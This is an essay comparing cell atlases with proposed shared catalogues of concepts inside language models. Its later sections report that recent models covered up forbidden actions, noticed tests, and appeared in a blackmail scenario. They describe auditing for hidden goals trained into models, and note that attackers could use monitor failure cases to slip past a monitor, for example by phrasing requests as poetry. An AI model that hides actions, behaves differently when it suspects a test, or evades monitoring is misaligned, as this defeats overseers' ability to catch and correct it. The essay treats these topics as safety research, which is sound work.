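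Causal tests are much easier on a model than on a cell. Because sequencing destroys cells, biologists have to compare silenced cells with others, and the two groups also differ by chance. If a gene's activity varies between cells with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages of two groups of n cells has a standard error of

√(2/n).

With 400 cells per group, this is 0.07, so a true effect of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,700 per group, it is 0.034, and the same effect would usually be detectable.

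A researcher can run a language model on a sentence, record every activation, change one latent by an exact amount and run the same sentence again. If the random choices in the calculation are held fixed, any difference in the output comes from the edit. The edit is always made as specified, whereas a guide RNA in a cell experiment can fail to silence its gene. One sentence is therefore enough to show that an effect occurred, but the researcher still needs many different sentences to find out how general it is.

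Even when a researcher changes only part of an activation, the result may be one that the model would never produce by itself, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note. This is less of a problem with cells, because a cell that survives the loss of a gene is at least in a state that a living cell can sustain.

### Effects as evidence for a list

If the inventory view is right, changing a real unit should have effects that fit its name. Changing some of the Geneformer latents does have such effects, though the test was lenient. The results for partly random dictionaries are harder to explain on this view, because these dictionaries work about as well as trained ones for editing a model, even though they have learned little about its units. Supporters of the inventory view now need a causal test that trained dictionaries pass and partly random ones fail.

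The uses of language latents fit the convention view, because whether information about language should be removed or strengthened depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one system that removes it from text vectors, so that a search in English can find documents in French, and others that strengthen it to control which language a model writes in. But in CLaS-Bench, a direction computed for steering did much better than latents, which suggests that a dictionary of latents may be a poor convention for steering.

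The T cell map supports the objection to lists that an entry's role depends on its context. A list recording only that a gene controls part of the immune response would omit whether it does so at rest, during an infection or both. Geneformer's latents illustrate the difference between parts and mechanisms, because they group genes into familiar pathways but reveal little about which genes control which. A better list could not fix this if the model lacks that knowledge.

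Researchers could add causal links to a catalogue, as Kendiukhov began to do, but the catalogue would become very large. The 120 latents in that experiment had more than 400 links each. At the same rate, the full Geneformer catalogue would contain about 36 million links.

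## How biologists maintain a shared reference

A list of cell types starts going out of date as soon as biologists publish it, because laboratories keep producing new data and coining new names. A genetic reference is easier to maintain because researchers can file anything they learn about a genome by its position along the DNA, as Chen, Luo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward a unified information framework for cell atlas assembly*. Cells have no natural index like this, and even location in the body is an unreliable guide, because an individual cell has no exact fixed place within an organ. Biologists therefore have to look cell types up by name, and Chen and colleagues complained that the names were inconsistent between studies and sometimes within a single study.

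Several organisations now maintain identifiers, standard forms and review procedures. They have made it much easier to combine datasets from different laboratories, but have had less success in recording whose cells the data describe and in getting biologists to agree on which cell types exist.

### The Human Cell Atlas and its networks

Aviv Regev and Sarah Teichmann founded the Human Cell Atlas in 2016 as a grassroots consortium, and it now has almost 4,000 members in about 100 countries. Members work in 18 "biological networks", most of them devoted to one organ or body system, and each network builds its own atlas. In an interview with LeMieux (2026), *Human Cell Atlas at 10*, the geneticist Holger Heyn said that all the networks would have published or submitted their atlases in 2026. According to the Human Cell Atlas' *Governance* page, an Organizing Committee makes decisions, and a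 smaller Executive Committee handles routine work between meetings.

Published figures for the size of the collection differ. In November 2024, Neuroscience News' *Human Cell Atlas Transforms Understanding of Disease* put it at more than 100 million cells from over 10,000 people, while Li and Fang later gave a figure of 64.4 million. The first figure covers every cell that members had profiled, so it may include cells that were not yet in the shared collection.

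### Identifiers and standard fields

The Cell Ontology is a public dictionary of cell types that gives each one a permanent identifier. For example, granulocytes, a class of white blood cells, have the identifier CL:0000094. Biologists can change a type's name and keep its identifier, so old datasets remain usable. The ontology also links each type to broader ones, so a search for granulocytes can find both cells that one laboratory labelled "granulocyte" and cells that another labelled "neutrophil", which is a kind of granulocyte. A type can have more than one parent, so the ontology can include overlapping groupings that don't fit a strict tree like the one for the mouse brain.

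CELLxGENE, a public collection of single-cell data, uses such identifiers. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), a philanthropic organisation, runs it and publishes a schema that defines how contributors must format their files. Contributors describe each cell's type, its tissue, the sequencing method and the donor's sex and disease in fixed fields, using terms from public ontologies. Software can then combine files from two laboratories without anyone having to match one's "large bowel" to the other's "colon". Contributors may still enter "unknown" in some compulsory fields, including sex, so a completed field is not always informative.

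Groups that map the brain have thousands of clusters with no traditional name, so they name them by rule. The Allen Institute often combines a brain region or a marker gene with the chemical that a neuron releases. "Sst Gaba" refers to neurons that use the gene *Sst* and release GABA. Each entry also has an accession number specific to one version of the taxonomy, so later readers can identify exactly which grouping a study used. Domcke and Shendure's complaint about names built from marker genes applies here too, because "Sst Gaba" describes the cells but not how they develop.

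An identifier doesn't explain why someone gave a cell its label. The Cell Annotation Platform (CAP), a website where biologists label cells and discuss one another's labels, records the reasons. In the gut atlas, its entry for *Mast Cells*, immune cells involved in allergies, cites six genes as evidence, including *KIT* and *TPSAB1*, and places the cells under granulocytes. The fields for negative markers and for disagreements with the Cell Ontology are empty. The annotators note that the entry covers both mature mast cells and a dividing subset, so anyone who needs to separate the two can see that the label combines them.

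### The gut atlas, from plan to release

The Human Gut Cell Atlas shows how these parts work together. *A Roadmap for the Human Gut Cell Atlas* (Zilbauer, James and colleagues, September 2023) set out the plan. The gut network then collected existing datasets and standardised the information about each sample's location in the gut, the donor's health and the laboratory's methods.

Next, the network integrated the cells with scVI, treating each sample as a batch. It divided them into four lineages (lymphoid, myeloid, epithelial and stromal), then integrated and clustered each lineage again so that large differences between lineages would not hide small ones within them. This produced about 500 clusters. Annotators gave each cluster the finest label they could justify, and many clusters shared labels. The network put this draft on CAP and invited other researchers to vote and comment on the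 labels, as CAP announced in *New Publication*. Clinicians, immunologists, stem cell biologists and computational researchers also revised the labels at two international "jamborees", where they annotated cells together.

The consortium announced version 1.0 on October 22, 2026. Its data portal describes the result in *Human Gut Cell Atlas (HGCA) v1.0*.

| | Public draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
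| Cells | 959,289 | 944,390 |
| Samples | 503 | 502 |
| Donors | 266 | 265 |
| Sources | 27 datasets | 24 studies |
| Cell types | 105, preliminary | 94, in a five-level taxonomy |

One study can supply several datasets, so the fall from 27 to 24 may not mean that the network dropped any. The more interesting change is in the last row, where the list became about 10% shorter although the data shrank by less than 2%. Part of that could be a change in what the network counted, since the 94 are "homeostatic" identities, those found in a gut in its normal condition. But people evidently made some of the decisions that the clustering had left open, as we would expect on the convention view.

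Files from version 1.0 still contain the draft labels under the name ["hgca_celltype_v0"], and earlier versions on CAP keep the experts' comments, according to the platform's *Human Gut Cell Atlas (HGCA) v1*. So someone who used the draft can trace what became of each label.

The network also published scANVI models that copy the atlas's labels to new data. It tried the atlas on 987,466 cells from a study of inflammatory bowel disease, more cells than the atlas contains, and identified 42 additional healthy subtypes and states. For laboratory-grown intestinal organoids, the number of epithelial labels rose from 16 to 28. These gains are mostly in detail, and some of that detail could be wrong, because a copied label always comes from the atlas's own list, even when the new cells don't support such a fine distinction. The network has released its code but not yet a journal paper, which makes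 the tests hard to judge.

Its planned later versions will add more studies, technologies and groups of people within the same system of labels. Version numbers are a modest safeguard, but they keep earlier results interpretable when the list changes.

### HuBMAP and the second phase of the Human Cell Atlas

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded a separate project, the Human BioMolecular Atlas Program (HuBMAP), which puts more emphasis on where cells sit within a tissue. According to *HuBMAP Data Portal* (Turner, Smits and colleagues, 2026), the project worked mainly on ontologies, protocols and software in its first four years, from 2018 to 2022. Large-scale data production followed from 2022 to 2026. By August 2026, the portal had 9,316 public datasets of 26 types from 501 donors. Harvard Medical School announced the portal on November 2 in *Most Comprehensive Atlas of Healthy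 Human Tissue Launched To Help Understand Disease* (2026).

HuBMAP runs the same software on all data of a given type, which removes one source of batch effects. It also accepts analyses that laboratories did with their own methods, and lists them alongside its own. Each laboratory remains responsible for the quality of the datasets it submits, because its members know the tissue and the technology best. Turner and colleagues advise users to inspect a dataset before relying on it.

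The Human Cell Atlas is planning a second phase, HCA 2.0, which Heyn described as a five-year programme to map where cells sit within tissues, include more diverse donors and study disease as well as health. The consortium will launch it at a meeting in The Hague from June 29 to July 1, 2027. Heyn also said that the first phase had achieved its goal. That is fair if the goal was an atlas for each main organ, but the consortium still lists "a comprehensive reference atlas of the human body" among the aims of the second phase.

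### Missing information about donors

Standard fields are of little use if researchers leave them blank. Yang, Saravanan and colleagues examined 10,125 samples from the Human Cell Atlas in *Are different populations fairly represented in single-cell omic atlases?* (2026). They found no ancestry for 69.9% of the samples, even after searching the consortium's files and, where ancestry was missing there, the original papers. Sex was not recorded for 29.4%.

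Of the 3,043 samples with a recorded ancestry, 56.5% came from people of European ancestry. Europe has 9.4% of the world's population, so Europeans were overrepresented about sixfold. Another 21.1% of the samples came from Asians, who made up 59.4% of the world's population.

The missing records could distort these figures, so Yang and colleagues calculated how far the European share could move. About 1,719 samples are known to be European and 7,082 are unlabelled. If none of the unlabelled samples are European, the share is

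1,719 / 10,125 ≈ 17%,

and if all of them are, it is

(1,719 + 7,082) / 10,125 ≈ 87%.

Even the lower figure is well above 9.4%, so the overrepresentation is real regardless of what the missing records contain. But these records alone can't prove that Asians are underrepresented, because their share would be about 76% if every unlabelled sample came from an Asian donor.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information from RNA, because it contains many of the donor's genetic variants. *Establishment of the genetic ancestral diversity of single-cell atlases reveals heterogenous variation* (Neavin, Chou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that estimates ancestry from these variants. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.995 with those from whole-genome sequencing. Across 15,185 samples from four collections, including the Human Cell Atlas, CELLxGENE and HuBMAP, 77% had European-like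 ancestry, 8% African-like and 1% South Asian-like. The Oceanian-like share was 0.01%, which is one or two samples. The collections therefore probably aren't representative, even when samples without ancestry labels are counted. Researchers can't use RNA to recover some other unrecorded details, such as how long the tissue waited before processing.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that some populations have cell types that others lack, so the list of types may be sound even if most donors are European. Marker genes are more likely to be affected, because earlier studies found hundreds of genes whose activity in particular immune cells differs with ancestry. A gene that works as a marker in the sampled donors may be less reliable in people of other ancestries.

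The imbalance also differs between organs. Among samples with known ancestry, 79.3% of the lung network's were European, while 41.7% of the immune network's were Asian. A biologist comparing immune cells between the two collections is therefore partly comparing populations, another case of confounding.

Ancestry records can be nearly complete. In PsychAD, a collection of brain samples that Yang and colleagues also examined, only 0.6% lacked ancestry. Yang and colleagues want repositories to require studies to report donors' ancestry and sex, and they provide a checklist of 16 questions for new studies. They suggest spreading donors of different ancestries across batches, which would prevent the confounding fairly inexpensively. Recruiting more varied donors costs more. CZI gave $28 million to 16 teams working on this for the Human Cell Atlas, with researchers from 31 countries.

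### Too much of some cells, too few labels for others

Atlas builders use the tissue they can get, which is often blood, tissue left over from surgery or organs from deceased donors. More than a third of the samples that Yang and colleagues examined came from the immune network, compared with 7% from the lung network and 6% from the kidney network. Lymphoid cells, such as T cells and B cells, make up about 61% of the gut atlas, a proportion that reflects what laboratories chose to collect more than the makeup of the gut. A fifth of these lymphoid cells came from samples whose records name a disease, most often Crohn's disease, although the network took such tissue from areas next to the diseased part.

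All 572,267 cells in the gut atlas's lymphoid file were processed with kits from one company, 10x Genomics, so the 24 studies are less independent than they appear. They are all likely to miss any gene or fragile cell type that the company's chemistry misses.

Labels can take years to catch up with data. HuBMAP has labelled the cells in only 165 of its 9,316 datasets. Most of the rest should not be counted as a backlog, since many contain images or measurements of whole tissue, but the portal still has about ten times as many RNA-sequencing datasets as labelled ones. Azimuth, the software that assigns the labels, compares new cells with a reference for the same organ. HuBMAP currently supports it for the heart, lung and kidney, and a whole-body version is in development. New data from an organ can therefore accumulate without labels until biologists agree on a reference for it.

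Revising a reference is slow too. Sikkema and colleagues published the Human Lung Cell Atlas in 2023, and the lung network presented work on a second version at the Human Cell Atlas's *Toward HCA 2.0* session in June 2026.

### Who pays for upkeep

The same few organisations pay for much of this work. CZI was one of the consortium's first and largest funders, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2024) reported supporting a third of the more than 40 papers the Human Cell Atlas released together in November 2024. Because CZI also runs CELLxGENE, a change in its priorities could affect both the supply of new data and access to old data. Other sponsors reduce this risk somewhat. Zilbauer and colleagues list the Wellcome Trust, the UK's Medical Research Council and the European Union among the funders of the Human Cell Atlas, and in October 2026 Wellcome hosted a meeting on its second phase.

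HuBMAP depends on NIH funding, and its eight-year programme ends in 2026. Its planners required that the data and tools remain available after the funding stops, but maintaining them also takes money. Harvard Medical School's announcement of the portal included a notice that the future of its federally funded research "remains uncertain".

Biohub, a research organisation backed by CZI's founders, announced that it, the NIH, the US Department of Energy and other partners had committed nearly $2 billion to new data for AI models of disease. That money may not pay for the less visible work of correcting labels, answering comments and deciding when two names mean the same cell type. For the gut atlas, which covers one organ, this work took three years and two international meetings.

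### What the standards leave in dispute

Biologists who follow these standards now largely agree on which fields to fill in when describing a cell, which identifiers to use and where to record the evidence. They can still disagree about what the cell is. For example, biologists who divide the lung's secretory cells differently could all attach valid identifiers to their labels. The parent-child links would show that all the labels refer to secretory cells, but not which division is right.

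The standards also don't specify how finely to divide cells into types. *Holger Heyn appointed Vice Co-Chair of the Human Cell Atlas* (CNAG, 2026) reports 121 cell types in the human tonsil atlas from CNAG, Heyn's institute, and the lung atlas has 61. The tonsil is unlikely to have twice as many kinds of cell as the lung, so much of the difference probably comes from how finely each group divided its cells, and perhaps from whether it counted temporary states.

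Even a single consortium can produce rival lists for the same organ. *How Exactly Does One Map Human Gut*, published by MDedge, describes how a 2024 gut atlas was built. That atlas sorted about 1.1 million healthy cells into 136 groups, compared with 94 in the new release. Some of the extra groups are expected, because the 2024 atlas runs from the mouth to the anus and the new one begins at the duodenum, just below the stomach. Someone would have to match the two lists entry by entry to find out how many of the others are real disagreements. The consortium calls the newer atlas its first "official" reference for the intestine, so laboratories know which list to use, but this doesn't show that its divisions are better.

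## What a shared catalogue for frontier models would need

Interpretability researchers already have public dictionaries, software that loads them and a website that displays them, but nothing like the jamborees where experts labelled the gut atlas. Most of the public material concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A safety catalogue would be most useful for frontier models, the most capable of their time, but their developers usually keep the weights private.

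### Dictionaries anyone can download

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) succeeds the dictionaries used in many of the experiments above. It includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each layer has SAEs at three places in the computation, with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. Four layers of each model also have SAEs in other sizes, up to a million latents.

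The release also includes transcoders. An SAE rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's block of neurons from its input, so its latents describe a step in the computation. This partly answers the complaint, based on Posner and colleagues' account of mechanisms, that a flat list of entities omits what they do.

The new Gemma Scope release includes SAEs trained with extra random seeds, for one combination of size and sparsity at the four main layers, so researchers can measure stability across seeds. The first release used the same seed for all its SAEs. The SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma started as copies of the base versions' SAEs and were then trained on conversations. Each latent in a chat SAE therefore comes from a known latent in a base SAE, a small exception to the rule that latents have no lineage.

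*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models. Its layers, sizes and sparsity settings multiply out to 544 SAEs with about 37 million latents. The team uses the SAEs as tools for building models. When a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the latents by strength and found a very active one for Chinese text, number 6159. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. A repair like this requires naming only one latent, so it gives developers little reason to name the rest.

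### What the public pages record

Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent or neuron, is the nearest thing to a public atlas. In November 2026 its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Researchers can load many of the dictionaries through SAELens, an open-source library, and compare whole dictionaries with SAEBench, a public benchmark from 2025.

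Each Neuronpedia page has an address made up of a model, a dictionary and a latent's number. For example, the page for latent 79769 in a layer-11 dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B gives the label "priorities" and names the language model that wrote the label. The address identifies a latent rather than a concept, so the same concept has an unrelated number in layer 12 or in a retrained dictionary.

A label can have little evidence behind it. Neuronpedia labels latent 28666 in a dictionary for Pythia 70M "terms related to cell types and characteristics in biological contexts". The page shows no example texts, only the message "No Known Activations", yet it lists the latent as active on 0.01% of tokens, which would be about 420 of the 4.2 million in its sample. The tokens that the latent most promotes in the model's output include "park", "Proof" and "shots", which have little to do with cells. The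 label has no score, comments or second opinion. A better-studied latent may have a fuller page, but a reader who searched for "cell types" and found this one would have no good way to tell whether the label is right.

Set beside the work of the biological consortia, the public tools cover roughly the upper half of this list.

| Job | For cells | For open language models |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying shared data | Human Cell Atlas | Gemma Scope 2, *Qwen-Scope* |
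| Keeping a common format | CELLxGENE schema | SAELens |
| Showing each entry publicly | Cell Annotation Platform | Neuronpedia |
| Comparing methods | scIB | SAEBench |
| Fitting new data to a fixed reference | scArches, Symphony | SharedSAE, Atlas-Alignment |
| Giving each concept a permanent identifier | Cell Ontology | Nobody, apparently |
| Organising expert review and recording dissent | Jamborees, votes and comments | Comments on single latents |
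| Publishing numbered versions of the list | Gut atlas releases | Nobody, apparently |

The last three jobs need people more than software. Neuronpedia also depends on a few organisations for its material, much as cell atlases depend on CZI. However, it became open source in March 2025 and released 4 terabytes of data, so somebody else could maintain the pages if the site closed.

### Private models and short lives

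Researchers need a model's activations to train an SAE on it or to fit it to an existing dictionary, and outsiders can't get these for Anthropic's or OpenAI's private models. They can study open models as stand-ins, and *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) puts the best of these about six months behind the best private ones. A stand-in may still lack what an auditor is worried about. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

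A developer could download a common dictionary, fit its private model to it in-house and publish only the matches and their test scores, as a hospital can with a frozen scArches atlas. SharedSAE shows that this is technically possible, at least with small models. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's results. They would also learn nothing about a concept that only the private model has, because the common dictionary would have no entry for it.

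Models also change much faster than organs. *Average-Case Lower Bounds* lists five DeepSeek models from September 2025 to November 2026. *Qwen-Scope* appeared in May 2026 and covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but by October and November researchers at Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were publishing work on Qwen3.6. The gut atlas took three years. If cataloguing a single model took as long, hardly anyone would still be using that model by the end, so a catalogue has to carry over from one model to the next to be worth the labour.

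### The cost of training and storage

The figures for Qwen3.5-27B show how large a full set of dictionaries can get. Its activations have 5,120 dimensions, and each SAE has 81,920 latents. The encoder and decoder together therefore have

2 × 5,120 × 81,920 ≈ 839 million weights.

With 64 layers and two sparsity settings, there are 128 SAEs. Together they have about 107 billion weights, roughly four times as many as the model itself, and take up about 215 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If developers keep the number of latents at 16 times the number of dimensions, as here, doubling the number of dimensions makes each SAE four times larger.

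Dictionaries that span several layers take more computing resources to train. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation with software that skips inactive latents and split the weights across many chips. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

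This is a serious expense for a university but probably a minor one for a company that can train a frontier model. Cost is therefore a better explanation for why outsiders don't build these catalogues than for why developers don't.

### Who else could use the list

McDougall and colleagues suggest using their dictionaries to detect or fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They also suggest using the dictionaries to find new jailbreaks so that testers can discover weaknesses before attackers do, though attackers could use the dictionaries the same way.

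For an open model, a public entry for "refusing a harmful request" would add little risk, because anyone with the weights can already find such a direction by taking the difference in mean activations between sets of labelled examples. An attacker can't edit a private model's activations, but could use a catalogue to evade monitoring. For example, if an entry shows that a latent used for monitoring misses requests written as poetry, the attacker could write a harmful request as a poem. Failure cases are the most useful part of an entry for both users and attackers. For private models, a sensible compromise might be to publish the names and scores but share the failure cases only with vetted researchers.

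### What the leading companies are working on

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by decomposing them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that its priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research. One practical reason Lindsey gives is that reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Another is that recent Claude models have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators then want to know what drove a particular decision.

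Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. McDougall and colleagues, who overlap with that team, say they are now more excited about using existing SAEs to debug strange behaviour than about designing new kinds.

OpenAI describes using an SAE this way, as a search index for one investigation. Its researchers collected 35 pairs of answers to prompts that a misaligned model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly. For each latent, they compared how much it contributed to the bad answers and to the good ones, then kept the 100 latents with the largest difference. The words closest to these latents' directions included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". The researchers didn't need reliable names for the SAE's other latents.

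Anthropic has also published evidence that some concepts should be catalogued before others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The paper identifies this set with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the concepts a model is poised to put into words. A catalogue could start with this set and be far shorter, but it would then leave out the automatic processing, which probably includes Smith's internal counters and perhaps some dangerous habits.

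Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes an improved version of the lens that comes with public code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. Because the lens gives its results as tokens, the model's vocabulary can serve as the list of entries. This avoids arguments about naming, but it splits up any concept that takes a whole sentence to express.

### Descriptions without a list

A more radical alternative is to drop fixed entries and describe each activation in ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the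 pair for accurate reconstructions. Together they form an autoencoder like an SAE, but with a paragraph of text in place of the list of active latents.

For the activation (3, 2) from the earlier example, the verbalizer might write "a French sentence about a dog", from which the reconstructor could recover 3 for French and 2 for dogs. The verbalizer could also describe something that no dictionary has an entry for. In a simulated test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the description of one activation included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had not written anything like that.

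Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. In a separate auditing game, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, investigators succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method's descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools, including SAEs. SAE dictionaries therefore did worse at the kind of open-ended search they are supposed to be good for, though most attempts with the descriptions also failed.

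Anthropic found that the descriptions sometimes mention details that aren't in the text, so it looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Training doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, because the reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can use them. If the two copies came to use "a whale plays the violin" as a code for (3, 2), the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false.

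Training a natural language autoencoder starts from another model's guesses about what the model under study might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of absurd guesses, using Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that had started from plausible guesses, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a description is correct, as it was for the barely trained SAEs.

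Free text also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so it can't be run on every word of a long transcript. It also still needs something like a list. Someone had to decide which descriptions counted as suspicion before reporting that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems. Comparing that figure with the next model's requires keeping the same definition, which amounts to maintaining a catalogue with one entry.

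The two approaches may work best together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed the directions of SAE latents to a verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels, more cheaply than by asking a frontier model. When they gave the reconstructor ordinary labels, its output almost always matched the latent's direction very poorly. Lin and Chanin don't know why the labelling works and ask readers to treat it with great caution.

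### Going back to neurons

In autumn 2026 some researchers began to argue that interpretability researchers had given up on neurons too soon. One of them, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, had co-authored *Zoom In*. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 to ordinary design faults instead of superposition. Improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

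In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its main type of neuron raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered much more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions that predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be strongly active in a passage.

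If this holds up, it would make a catalogue easier to keep. A model's neurons are the same for everyone who downloads it, so there is no need to train a dictionary, choose its size or deal with variation between seeds. Each neuron can be permanently identified by its position, much like a gene on the genome. But the 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, and the average rise in prediction error could be small even if something rare was lost. The next model will also have different neurons, so the problem of matching concepts between models remains.

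A shared catalogue should record what each entry does to the model's output as well as what activates it, because a name based only on activation can miss the effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

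### One record, filled in

In the example record below, the models, numbers, reviewers and the prefix "MC" (for "model concept") are invented. The record covers a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because Anthropic's results suggest that auditors would want that concept catalogued.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MC:0000412 |
| Name | Suspected test of the model |
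| Parent | MC:0000090, beliefs about the current situation |
| Model and layer | Model A, layer 31, latent 10,482 |
| Same concept elsewhere | Model B, layer 30, latent 7,731; strengths correlate at 0.8 |
| Stability | Matching latent in 17 of 20 retrained dictionaries (0.85) |
| Description | Active when the text looks like a staged test of an AI system |
| Description score | 95% against random texts; 75% against contrived fiction |
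| Causal test | Switching it off cuts remarks about being tested from 30% of answers to 12%; a random edit of equal size gives 29% |
| Known gaps | Usually inactive on tests written as computer code, where a narrower latent is active |
| Version | 1.1; version 1.0 had no fiction test |
| Dissent | Reviewer 3 thinks the concept is "artificial situation" |

Both description scores are for the same latent. Suppose it is active on 45 of 50 staged tests, on none of 50 random texts and on 20 of 50 short stories with contrived plots. When the staged tests are scored alongside the random texts, the description is right in 95 of 100 cases (45 + 50). With the stories in place of the random texts, it is right in only 75 (45 + 30). If the page gave only the first score, the name would look nearly settled, even though the second score is good evidence for Reviewer 3's position.

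Reviewer 3's objection can be tested. If the concept is "artificial situation", the latent should also be active on riddles and on the hypothetical cases that law students discuss. If it is, the curators would have to decide whether they had misnamed the concept or found a broader one. They could correct a name without changing the identifier, as in the Cell Ontology. If the meaning has changed, it would be safer to retire MC:0000412, point to its replacement and never reuse the number, because earlier safety reports may have relied on the old definition.

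Each identifier refers to a concept, and each latent is evidence that a particular model has that concept. When developers replace Model A, the curators add a line for the new model to the entry or note that they looked and found no match. The parent field could hold more than one parent, and an entry for concepts that form a loop, such as the days of the week, could list a group of latents.

### A pilot on open models

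Researchers could test whether such records are worth keeping without access to any private model. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B are about the same size, and both have public SAEs for layer 31, roughly halfway through each model. Using the 65,536-latent dictionary for Gemma and the 81,920-latent one for Qwen would give researchers 147,456 latents to describe.

Automatic descriptions would be cheap. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, two independent descriptions of each of the catalogue's 147,456 latents would cost between about $260 and $1,700 in total. The main constraint is human review, which at ten minutes per latent would take one person 24,576 hours, or about 12 working years.

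The pilot should therefore review perhaps 300 concepts, which could include common ones, such as languages, and rare ones that matter for safety. Six reviewers spending ten minutes on each concept would need 300 hours. As in the lung atlas, they would see where the automatic labels conflict, but they should write down their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. Gemma Scope 2 already has some SAEs trained with different seeds for measuring stability, but the team would have to train extra ones for Qwen. A copy of each model with random weights would again serve as the control.

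Two experiments would then test the catalogue. In the first, the team would freeze the 300 identifiers and add Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model of the same size. They would record how many concepts they could match and how many definitions they had to change. A catalogue that needs rewriting for a closely related model would be unlikely to work for a frontier model with a new design.

The other would compare tools. Researchers would fine-tune a copy of Gemma on an invented concept or a hidden goal, without telling the auditors what it was. Some auditors would get the catalogue, some a natural language autoencoder, and some only ordinary probes and the model's written output. Neuronpedia already hosts a suitable autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, according to Lin and Chanin, though it reads layer 41 and would need checking on the altered copy. The invented concept would have no entry in the catalogue,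 so auditors using the catalogue could succeed only by noticing strong activity that the existing entries don't explain. The researchers should also count false alarms on an unaltered copy, because otherwise an auditor who reports a hidden goal in every model would get a perfect score.
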